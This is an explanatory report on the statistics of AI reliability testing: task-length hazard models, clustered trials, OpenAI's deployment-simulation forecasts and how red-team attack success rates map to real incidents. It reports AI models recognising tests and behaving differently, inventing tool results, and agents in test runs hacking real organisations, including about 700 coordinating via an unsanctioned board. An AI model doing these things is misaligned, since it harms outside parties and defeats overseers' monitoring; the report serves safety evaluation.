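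If steps are independent, counting steps instead of tasks doesn't change the amount of testing needed. With 1,000 steps per task, supporting a 1% failure rate per task takes 300 tasks without a failure, and supporting the equivalent rate of 10^-5 per step takes the same 300,000 steps. But 300,000 steps from three very long tasks would be much weaker evidence if some tasks are harder than others.

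### The half-life model

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure based on task length. The paper is from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. Task length is the time a human expert needs for the task, not the time the agent spends on it. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts that the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success 80% of the time.

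Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard*, the chance of failing in the next minute of human working time if it has not failed yet. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Ord's rationale is that a long task consists of many subtasks and the agent has to get all of them right. It makes no difference whether someone describes the work as one 60-minute task or six 10-minute tasks.

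The model predicts every other horizon from the 50% one. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of its length, the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth, and each further nine divides it by ten. METR's measurements show a larger drop:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, half-life model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original task suite | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes |
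| Claude Opus 4.6, larger task suite | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes |

Ord considered the first result close enough, given the noise. The other two miss by factors of three and four, although the 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty. METR (2026) introduced the larger suite with *Time Horizon 1.1*, which raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. The values for Opus 4.6 date from February 2026, before METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure in March.

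Later pairs are less informative because the tasks have become too easy for the best models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve,

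S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the scale and k the shape. With k = 1 the hazard is constant, and with k below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The estimates clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and came to about 0.37 for humans. At k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon, which is much nearer to what METR finds.

### Unequal tasks

A mix of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard seem to fall even when it is constant on every task. Suppose an agent's half-life is 16 hours on the easy half of the tasks and one hour on the hard half. Among tasks that take a person three hours, it completes 88% of the easy ones and 12.5% of the hard ones, or about 50% overall. At 40 minutes it completes 97% and 63%, or 80% overall. The 80% horizon is therefore 22% of the 50% horizon, compared with 32% under a single constant hazard. At 12 hours the agent still succeeds 30% of the time, while a single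 half-life of three hours would predict 6%. The hazard seems to fall because the hard tasks produce most of the early failures.

Real tasks do differ this much. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks and always failed on another third. For most of them, 50% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it succeeded or of its chance of succeeding on another try.

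Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that many curves like METR's could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, and that no such curve, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises during a task. Repeated runs of the same task can test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally demanding two-hour task, so the agent should succeed in both one-hour runs as often as it succeeds in the single two-hour run.

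By the same reasoning, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all of four runs should be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Agents that succeed once are more likely to succeed again than would be expected under constant hazards, which suggests, if anything, a rising hazard.

Zhao's own estimates agree for the five strongest models on the original suite. On the newer suite, the estimates depend on how METR obtained the human times. When only tasks that people had completed while being timed were included, none of ten models showed a clear rise. The result also assumes that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one, and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If tasks get harder faster than they get longer, the data would look the same.

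Human time seems to be an uneven unit of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. According to METR (2026), the choice of tasks also matters more than the choice of curve. Its suite has only about 230 tasks to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours.

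For reliability targets, the trouble is greatest at the high success rates that people actually want. These are the 99% horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 under three curves that all pass through its measured 50% horizon:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Log-logistic (METR's type), also through the measured 80% horizon | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |
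| Weibull, also through the measured 80% horizon | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds |

None of the values in the last column were measured. In the fits Ord discusses, the Weibull and log-logistic curves match the data about equally well, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of twenty. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

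### Campaigns of attempts

When the danger is that an agent completes a harmful project, one trial is the whole campaign, and the risk depends on what the agent loses when an attempt fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2024 test of two Gemini models. The testers had divided a task into four milestones and started each model ten times from a prepared state just before each milestone. Neither model passed a milestone without help in any of its 40 attempts.

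Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If the chance of passing were 8.8% for every milestone, a record of 40 misses would have a probability of 2.5%, so 8.8% is the highest chance consistent with the record at that confidence level.

If every miss sends the agent back to the start, it has to pass four milestones in a row. The probability of that is 0.088^4, or about 6 × 10^-5. In B attempts such a run can begin at B − 3 places, so the chance of finishing is at most

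(B − 3) × 6 × 10^-5

which stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. (A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185.) If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough, however many misses come between them. The chance is then 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the limit is 10. An agent with the same 8.8% chance and 169 attempts would almost certainly finish.

The word "attempt" is also ambiguous here. If a trial means starting from the beginning and continuing until the first miss, the reset case allows 166 trials, and a trial that ends at the third milestone uses three attempts.

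These limits hold only if the agent's chance of passing each milestone never rises above the tested one, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the link to deployment an untested assumption. Suppose a single hidden fact, such as whether the target computer has a certain flaw, decides every attempt in a campaign and favours the agent 8.8% of the time. The agent then has an 8.8% chance of passing all four milestones in four attempts, instead of 0.006%. An agent that learns from its misses would also break the assumption.

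### The same prompt many times

Users often repeat a question, and many users ask the same one. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) gave a model the same prompts 100 times at each of several temperatures, which control how random the answers are. The failure rate was 5.5% at temperature zero, where answers should hardly vary, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. In a second experiment with about 225 prompts, four models looked similar after up to three answers per prompt but differed considerably after 20 to 100.

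A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three samples and a 0.6% chance of passing a hundred, so short tests miss most such prompts. Broadwater concludes that short tests underestimate the risk. This is true for a particular prompt that people will use heavily, but testing each prompt once still gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate over all prompts. Testing each prompt once can't distinguish occasional failures on every prompt from constant failures on a few, as with systems A and B earlier. Repeating each prompt can, but Broadwater counts every answer as an independent trial, which overstates the evidence about prompts in general.

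### Clustered trials

Trials in the same conversation share a history. If the model misreads a patient's age in its second answer, it may repeat the mistake in the next twenty. Trials by one user share that user's language, profession and way of asking questions. They may also share notes that the assistant keeps between conversations. Even separate runs can fail together if they start at the same time on a faulty server, which is why Zhao compared runs from different batches.

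Statisticians describe this with the correlation ρ between two trials in the same cluster. If n trials come in clusters of m, they contain about as much information about the average failure rate as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With 225 prompts and 100 answers to each, there are 22,500 answers:

| Correlation between answers to the same prompt | Effective number of trials |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22,500 |
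| 0.1 | 2,060 |
| 0.5 | 450 |
| 1 | 225 |

If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, 100 answers give only about twice as much information as one. A tester who wants the average failure rate would learn more by spending the money on new prompts. The correlation between an agent's runs of the same task appears to be substantial. Zhao reports that in METR's data, all runs of a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

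If a test produces no failures, nobody can estimate ρ from it. Suppose 3,000 users each send 100 queries and none fails. Counting these as 300,000 independent trials gives a 95% confidence bound on the failure rate of one in 100,000. If ρ is only 0.05, the effective number of trials is about 50,000 and the bound is roughly one in 17,000. A tester who knows nothing about ρ can treat each user as one trial and conclude, at the same confidence, that fewer than one user in 1,000 experiences any failure. The failure rate per query can't be higher than the share of users who experience a failure, so it is also below one in 1,000, a bound a hundred times weaker than the one that assumes independence.

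### Choosing the unit

The target should use the smallest unit that contains everything between the input and the harm, including retries and corrections. For emergency advice, that unit is the conversation, because the patient acts on the final advice. With five responses in each conversation, the earlier limit of one failure in 30 million responses becomes one in 6 million conversations. For an agent that issues refunds, the unit is the completed request, and for an attacker who wants a weapon, it is the campaign. Per-token and per-step rates help engineers find faults, but a developer shouldn't compare them with a limit on harm.

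For the confidence bound, one trial should be the largest group of outcomes that could plausibly share a cause. This group is often larger than the unit in the target. A developer may set a failure limit per conversation but still have to count users, or groups of similar users, as trials when working out how low a failure rate a test with no failures supports.

Experiments could show when it is safe to count smaller units as trials. To test for a constant hazard, developers could build the same tasks in several lengths and run each version many times in separate batches. If the hazard is constant, an agent that fails 10% of the time on a 100-step task should fail 19% of the time on the 200-step version and 34% on the 400-step version. Lower rates would suggest that the agent recovers from errors or becomes more reliable as the task goes on, and higher rates would suggest that its errors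 accumulate. To test independence within conversations, developers could ask the same questions at the start of a new conversation and after fifty messages, some of which contain a mistake. For campaigns, they could compare how often the agent succeeds when it continues from states it reached itself and when it starts from prepared states.

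## Whether test inputs resemble deployment

A test can have enough independent trials, counted in the right unit, and still give the wrong failure rate if its inputs differ from those in real use. Software engineers have a long-standing method for matching test inputs to real use, and OpenAI has tried a version of it on its own models.

### Building an operational profile

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed the method for conventional software. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993), he used operational profiles to decide where to focus development effort as well as what to test.

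His profiles divide the use of a system into operations. An operation, according to the lecture slides of Briand (2010), is a short task different enough from the others to be likely to contain different faults. It may be a user's command, a response to another system or a routine job such as a backup. The analyst lists everyone and everything that can start an operation, then works out how often each operation occurs. Most of these numbers come from records of earlier versions. New features need estimates, which the analyst checks with the customer. Dividing each operation's hourly rate by the total gives its probability.

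In an example from Musa (1999), 18% of a telephone call-forwarding system's operations are voice calls answered by a subscriber without a pager. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen operations would therefore include about 1,800 such calls.

The result depends on these proportions because faults affect only some operations. As *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model* points out, a program with known errors can still serve people reliably if they never use the defective parts. If wᵢ is the share of use that consists of inputs of kind i, and pᵢ is the failure rate on that kind, the overall failure rate is

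p = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Suppose a rare kind of input makes up 0.1% of use and fails once in a thousand, while everything else fails once in a million. Then

p = 0.999 × 10^-6 + 0.001 × 10^-3 ≈ 2 × 10^-6

The rare kind of input causes half of all failures. If its share rises to 1%, the failure rate becomes 1.1 × 10^-5, about 5.5 times as high, even though the system handles each kind as well as before.

A developer who has measured each kind of input separately can put the new shares into the formula without repeating the test. That doesn't work for kinds that nobody tested, such as the one that switches on the hidden maintenance mode in Ladkin and Littlewood's example.

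### What changes an AI system's profile

A telephone company could expect next year's calls to look much like this year's. The inputs to an AI assistant change faster:

- New users bring other languages, professions and problems, for example when a developer makes a model free.
- New tools create inputs that did not exist before. An assistant that gains access to email has to read messages from strangers as well as from its user.
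- Users adapt to the model. Once it answers short programming questions well, people give it whole projects.
- World events and the school calendar change what people ask about.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 inputs it takes to be real and never on inputs it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of test inputs, the measured failure rate is one in a million, which is a hundred times too low. Running more trials would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

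### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI uses old conversations as test inputs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) pick user messages at random from conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and keep each conversation up to the chosen message. The new model writes the next answer, and a language model grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output. The share of answers flagged is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. To check the forecast, the researchers later apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

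The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four reasoning models in the GPT-5 series. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they looked at the outcomes. The main results use the revised forecasts.

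### Forecasts and outcomes

The best-known result covers 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold between models. Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in seven (54%).

Simulation was right in five cases where the difficult prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. But three of those five concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the difficult prompts. The difficult prompts therefore predicted no change, which counted as an error. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change 1.5-fold, so 92% is not the chance that any particular prediction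 of a rise or fall is right.

Forecasts of the rates themselves were generally within a factor of two to five of the outcome. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | Observed in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed in GPT-5.4 |
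|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is a success, because the simulation predicted a threefold increase that GPT-5.2's record gave no way to predict. The worst failure is the last row, calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low, and chance can't explain the gap. The forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three flagged answers in a sample of about 200,000 conversations, which would put the 95% upper bound at about four per 100,000.

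Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 missed by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error when deciding whether to release a model.

A developer could skip the simulation and assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that simulation would beat this assumption overall, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), although it came closer in 11 of the 20 categories. Simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and the 54% but not this comparison.

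Simulation outperformed a weaker baseline, rates estimated from the difficult prompts, in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). However, the researchers corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmatory.

Some of the simulation's bias seems to be the same from one model to the next. For harassment, the simulation gave 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, both well below the real rates. Multiplying GPT-5.2's observed rate by the simulated change gives about 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the observed 63.4. But across the nine kinds of disallowed content with published figures for both models, this correction would have reduced the typical error only from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4.

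### Where the errors came from

To separate the causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using GPT-5.4. The prompts and the model both matched deployment, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. To measure the effect of the prompts, they compared this simulation with one that replayed GPT-5.2's conversations using GPT-5.4.

The environment mattered more, especially for the largest errors. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated answers with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, and they have since fixed this. That is encouraging, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will do. But GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2 within a few months in the same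 product, so the prompts had little opportunity to change.

Recent conversations may also be better test inputs than a long history. For the median category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. This finding is hard to interpret because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks.

The forecasts cover only part of what people do with these models. The study left out temporary chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build products on the models. It also left out conversations with file attachments and conversations from users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Failures may do more harm in a business or in an agent with access to a company's servers, so the excluded traffic could matter out of proportion to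 its volume.

Each replay also stops after one answer. In real use, a person may object, ask for more or act on a mistake, and the model then responds. Adding several more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments.

### Recognition of tests

Replayed conversations largely avoided the problem of models recognising tests. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched its written reasoning for "metagaming" (any reasoning about how the developers oversee it) and for remarks about being tested for alignment.

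| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |
| Remarks about an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% (alignment tests only) |

GPT-5.2 seems to have relied on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or doing homework.

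Similar percentages show that the replays do not look like exams. A model might still be able to tell a replay from a live conversation, because nobody asked GPT-5.2 to compare the two. Remarks about testing were less than half as common in the replays as in real use. According to a reply to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, this is because tool errors and other surprises make models suspect a test, and the simpler simulation did not reproduce them well.

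### Agents with simulated tools

Agents are harder to replay because their actions have effects. If an unreleased model deletes a file or sends a message during the test, the test can cause the harm it was meant to predict. The researchers had another model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses. GPT-5.4 had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

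They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, was given one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it picked the simulation 11.6% of the time. With everything available, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

This shows only that the simulation looks real to GPT-5.4, not that it produces the right failure rates. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 gave better evidence, because the misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones. But the original conversation helps less when a new model takes a different course, which is when new failures are most likely. The study also forecasts GPT-5.5's behaviour as a coding agent but does not compare the forecasts with what GPT-5.5 later did.

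### Public conversations

Outside evaluators can't see a company's logs, so the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat results also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, where guessing would give 50%.

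That is a fairly small loss for conversations that were about two years old, which suggests that many of these behaviours depend only loosely on what people ask. But WildChat contains no modern agents, and outsiders usually can't read a model's hidden reasoning. Without that reasoning, the average error for deceptive behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance.

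### How far the forecasts reach

The published evidence supports rough forecasts for ordinary chat, down to rates of around one in 100,000. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The target derived earlier for emergency advice, one failure in 30 million responses, is 150 times lower.

Replaying more conversations would reduce the random error but not the bias. If a simulation makes harassment look 40% rarer than it is, it will do so however many conversations the developer replays. For a target of one failure in a billion, a developer would need at least 3 billion replays without a failure, and the untested part of real use would have to be less than a billionth of the total or safe for some other reason. The traffic that OpenAI excluded is surely a far larger share than that. Williams and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to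 find rarer failures, but it would still miss those that only a new tool or use makes possible.

OpenAI has continued to use deployment simulation while acknowledging its limits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method "still experimental" and warns that its biases are sometimes significant. The card treats the coding-agent results as additional evidence about use inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety outside it. In July, OpenAI used the method again to forecast changes in disallowed content for GPT-5.6. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

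No other developer appears to have published a replication by early October 2026. The closest work is *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), in which the bank Nubank describes simulated tests of its customer-service agents. The tests caught faulty tool calls before they reached customers, and a batch of 100 simulated sessions took less than ten minutes. But Nubank uses the tests to screen out bad versions and relies on live evaluation for deployment decisions, so its work does not test whether simulated failure rates match real ones.

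### What would support a release decision

A release decision compares a forecast with a limit, so the useful test is how often the forecast leads to the wrong side of it. Suppose a developer had allowed GPT-5.4 at most 20 incidents of each kind per 100,000 answers. The published forecasts and outcomes for the 20 behaviours would have given these errors:

| Basis for the decision | Accepted, but really above the limit | Rejected, but really below the limit |
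|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's observed rate | 3 | 2 |
| Simulated rate | 3 | 1 |
| Four times the simulated rate | 1 | 7 |

At this limit, simulation is hardly better than assuming no change. A fourfold safety margin prevents two of the three dangerous errors but still misses calculator hacking, and it rejects seven of the ten acceptable behaviours.

Developers would need many more such comparisons to choose a margin with confidence. Showing that a fourfold margin fails less than 5% of the time would take about 95 independent forecasts with no more than one failure. The 20 forecasts for one model count as fewer than 20 independent forecasts, because a single fault in the simulation can make several of them wrong. Several companies would therefore have to publish forecasts for many releases, freeze the forecasts and the software before each release, and cover business customers, attachments and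 agents.

Developers could use data they already have to test how new tools affect the accuracy of forecasts. A developer would take conversations from just before it introduced web browsing or access to email, replay them with the model it released next, and compare the resulting forecasts with logs from after the release. If the errors are no larger than for releases without new tools, forecasts could help decide whether to launch a model with new abilities. If they are much larger, the developer would need evidence from a limited release before giving everyone access.

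## How red-team success rates relate to deployment incident rates

A red team's success rate is measured only on attacks, while nearly all real conversations are with ordinary users. A 20% success rate therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of real conversations will go wrong. Estimating a deployment incident rate from the attack success rate requires several other numbers, most of which developers don't publish.

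### The missing factors

Let a be the share of conversations that are attacks, s the chance that an attack succeeds, and h the average number of harms per success. Ordinary conversations fail by accident with probability p, and each of those failures causes g harms on average. The incident rate, in harms per conversation, is

a × s × h + (1 − a) × p × g

If one conversation in 100,000 is an attack and 20% of attacks succeed, a billion conversations contain 10,000 attacks and 2,000 successes, or one success per 500,000 conversations. If one successful attack in 500 leads to harm, attacks cause four harmful incidents. If ordinary conversations fail once in a million and one such failure in 1,000 leads to harm, these failures add about one more incident.

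A model with an attack success rate of 2%, a tenth of this model's, can still have ten times as many successful attacks if it attracts more attackers. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, it will have 20,000 successful attacks per billion conversations.

The red team measures s only for its own goals and methods. Its members can judge how useful the harmful answers would be, which helps estimate h, but they can't observe whether anyone acts on those answers. The value of a has to come from traffic logs, where attacks that look innocent are easy to miss. Estimating p requires inputs that follow the operational profile. Difficult prompts are a poor substitute, as OpenAI's comparison with replayed conversations showed.

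A red team that fails at all 300 of its goals hasn't shown that the model is safe either. Even if those goals and methods were a random sample of what attackers try, s could be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, which allows 100 successes in the same billion conversations. The accident rate is also unchanged.

### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compares an attack success rate to the survival rate in a medical trial. Doctors use the trial's result to estimate survival among other patients. A red team's result likewise estimates the chance of success in some wider population of attacks. The red team has to define that population by specifying the goals and how common each one is, the attacker's resources and constraints, and what counts as success. Two attack success rates are comparable only if they accurately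 measure comparable quantities.

A red-team success rate is usually the share of goals the attacker achieves, and the attacker may make many attempts at each. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack method achieved 89% of its goals on Llama 2 13B, an older open model from Meta, compared with 31% for a rival method. But they sampled 392 answers per goal for their own method and one for the rival. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the difference is weak evidence about which method is better.

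Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repeated attempts matter by giving 100 harmful requests to two sizes of Llama 2. They used 49 decoding settings, which control how randomly a model chooses each token, and sampled 49 answers to each request under each setting. A single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time under all but the most random settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random.

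More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, so the average success rate stayed about the same. Over 49 attempts, however, a 3% chance per attempt becomes a 78% chance of at least one success.

Another test repeated 160 plain requests 50 times each at a highly random setting, and 83% of them succeeded at least once on the smaller Llama 2. The best of 17 published attack methods had scored 88% on that model, and many of the others had scored below 60%. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the judges were different, but a new attack method should have to beat simple repetition.

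Incident forecasts should use the number of attempts that real attackers make. If attackers keep starting new conversations until one works, they need five on average when s is 20% and fifty when it is 2%, but the number of successes is the same. If they give up after ten independent attempts, 89% of attackers succeed when s is 20% and 18% when it is 2%, so the tenfold reduction in s prevents about four-fifths of the successes.

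The choice of goals can change the success rate just as much. Chu and colleagues compiled the 160 requests as examples of what AI companies prohibit. Models answered between 31% and 52% of them without any attack, partly because some were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be clearly acceptable. A model that answered only the two acceptable requests would have an "attack success rate" of 20%.

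If a red team instead draws its goals from harmful requests that users actually send, its success rate describes how often the model complies with such requests in real use. This rate is close to the s in the formula, provided the red team also uses those users' methods.

The judge that decides which attacks succeeded adds its own errors. If it recognises a share t of true successes and wrongly accepts a share f of failures, the expected result is

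t × s + f × (1 − s)

Two models can both have a true attack success rate of 50% and still get different scores. If the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes on the first model, that model scores 46%. If the judge counts 90% and 30% on the second, that model scores 60%, although the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The choice of judge can also change which model appears more vulnerable. In one set of results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

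### Test results and real events

In July 2026, the UK's AISI ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

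The 8% belongs with the accidental failures in the formula, not the attack success rates, because nobody was attacking the models in these runs. However, AISI measured it under conditions that public products don't have, and it depends heavily on the mix of models. AISI counted 17 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of its 35 runs (3%). It counted none in the 44 runs with the other five models. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

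A follow-up produced a much higher number. Anthropic replayed the most serious run from a particular point, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The 83% is the chance of an attack once a run has reached that point. If only one run in 1,000 reached a similar point, the attack would occur in about 0.08% of runs.

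Developers have found similar events in their own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access. In six of those runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, a model entered a real organisation's systems.

The review missed some runs that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, selected 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and found the same four incidents but no others as serious.

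OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face the same month. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the experiments involved tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack.

| Event | Count | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK exercise, all models | 10 runs | 122 runs | 8% |
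| UK exercise, Mythos 5 | 9 runs | 43 runs | 21% |
| Claude tests, first review | 6 runs | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Claude tests, wider search | 4 incidents | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| Hugging Face attack, all agents | About 700 agents | Tens of thousands of agents | A few per cent at most |
| Hugging Face attack, agents on the board | About 700 agents | About 1,200 agents | 58% |

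The two shares for Claude differ about 5,000-fold, although they describe nearly the same events. The wider search included many transcripts from work unrelated to hacking, where such an incident was unlikely. The number of runs in which a model had both a hacking task and a live internet connection would be a more useful denominator, and it may be much smaller than 141,006.

The Hugging Face attack can count as 700 failures or as one. The agents recruited and instructed each other, so treating them as 700 independent trials would greatly overstate the evidence. The attack counts as one failure when estimating how often an outside company gets attacked.

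The shares in the table are fractions of tests or training runs, so they don't estimate how often agents do such things for customers. Estimating that would require the number of tasks customers give to agents, by type of task and level of access. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If there were 20,000 incidents, the rate would be one in 50,000 for a billion agent runs, or one in 5 million for 100 billion runs. Without the number of runs, nobody outside the companies can tell which is closer. Waymo's crash rates are informative because the company publishes its mileage as well as its crashes.

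### Incidents that nobody reports

The incident counts in the numerators are incomplete too. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Neither of the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had noticed anything. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

Outsiders sometimes find incidents first. According to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the research lab Transluce reported in late September that AI agents had tried and failed to hack a Canadian government website. The earliest attempt was about four months before the report, and Transluce couldn't confidently link the attempts to OpenAI.

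Public incident databases depend on public reports and voluntary submissions, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, reliance on the media favours large, English-speaking companies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that seven submitters account for more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database.

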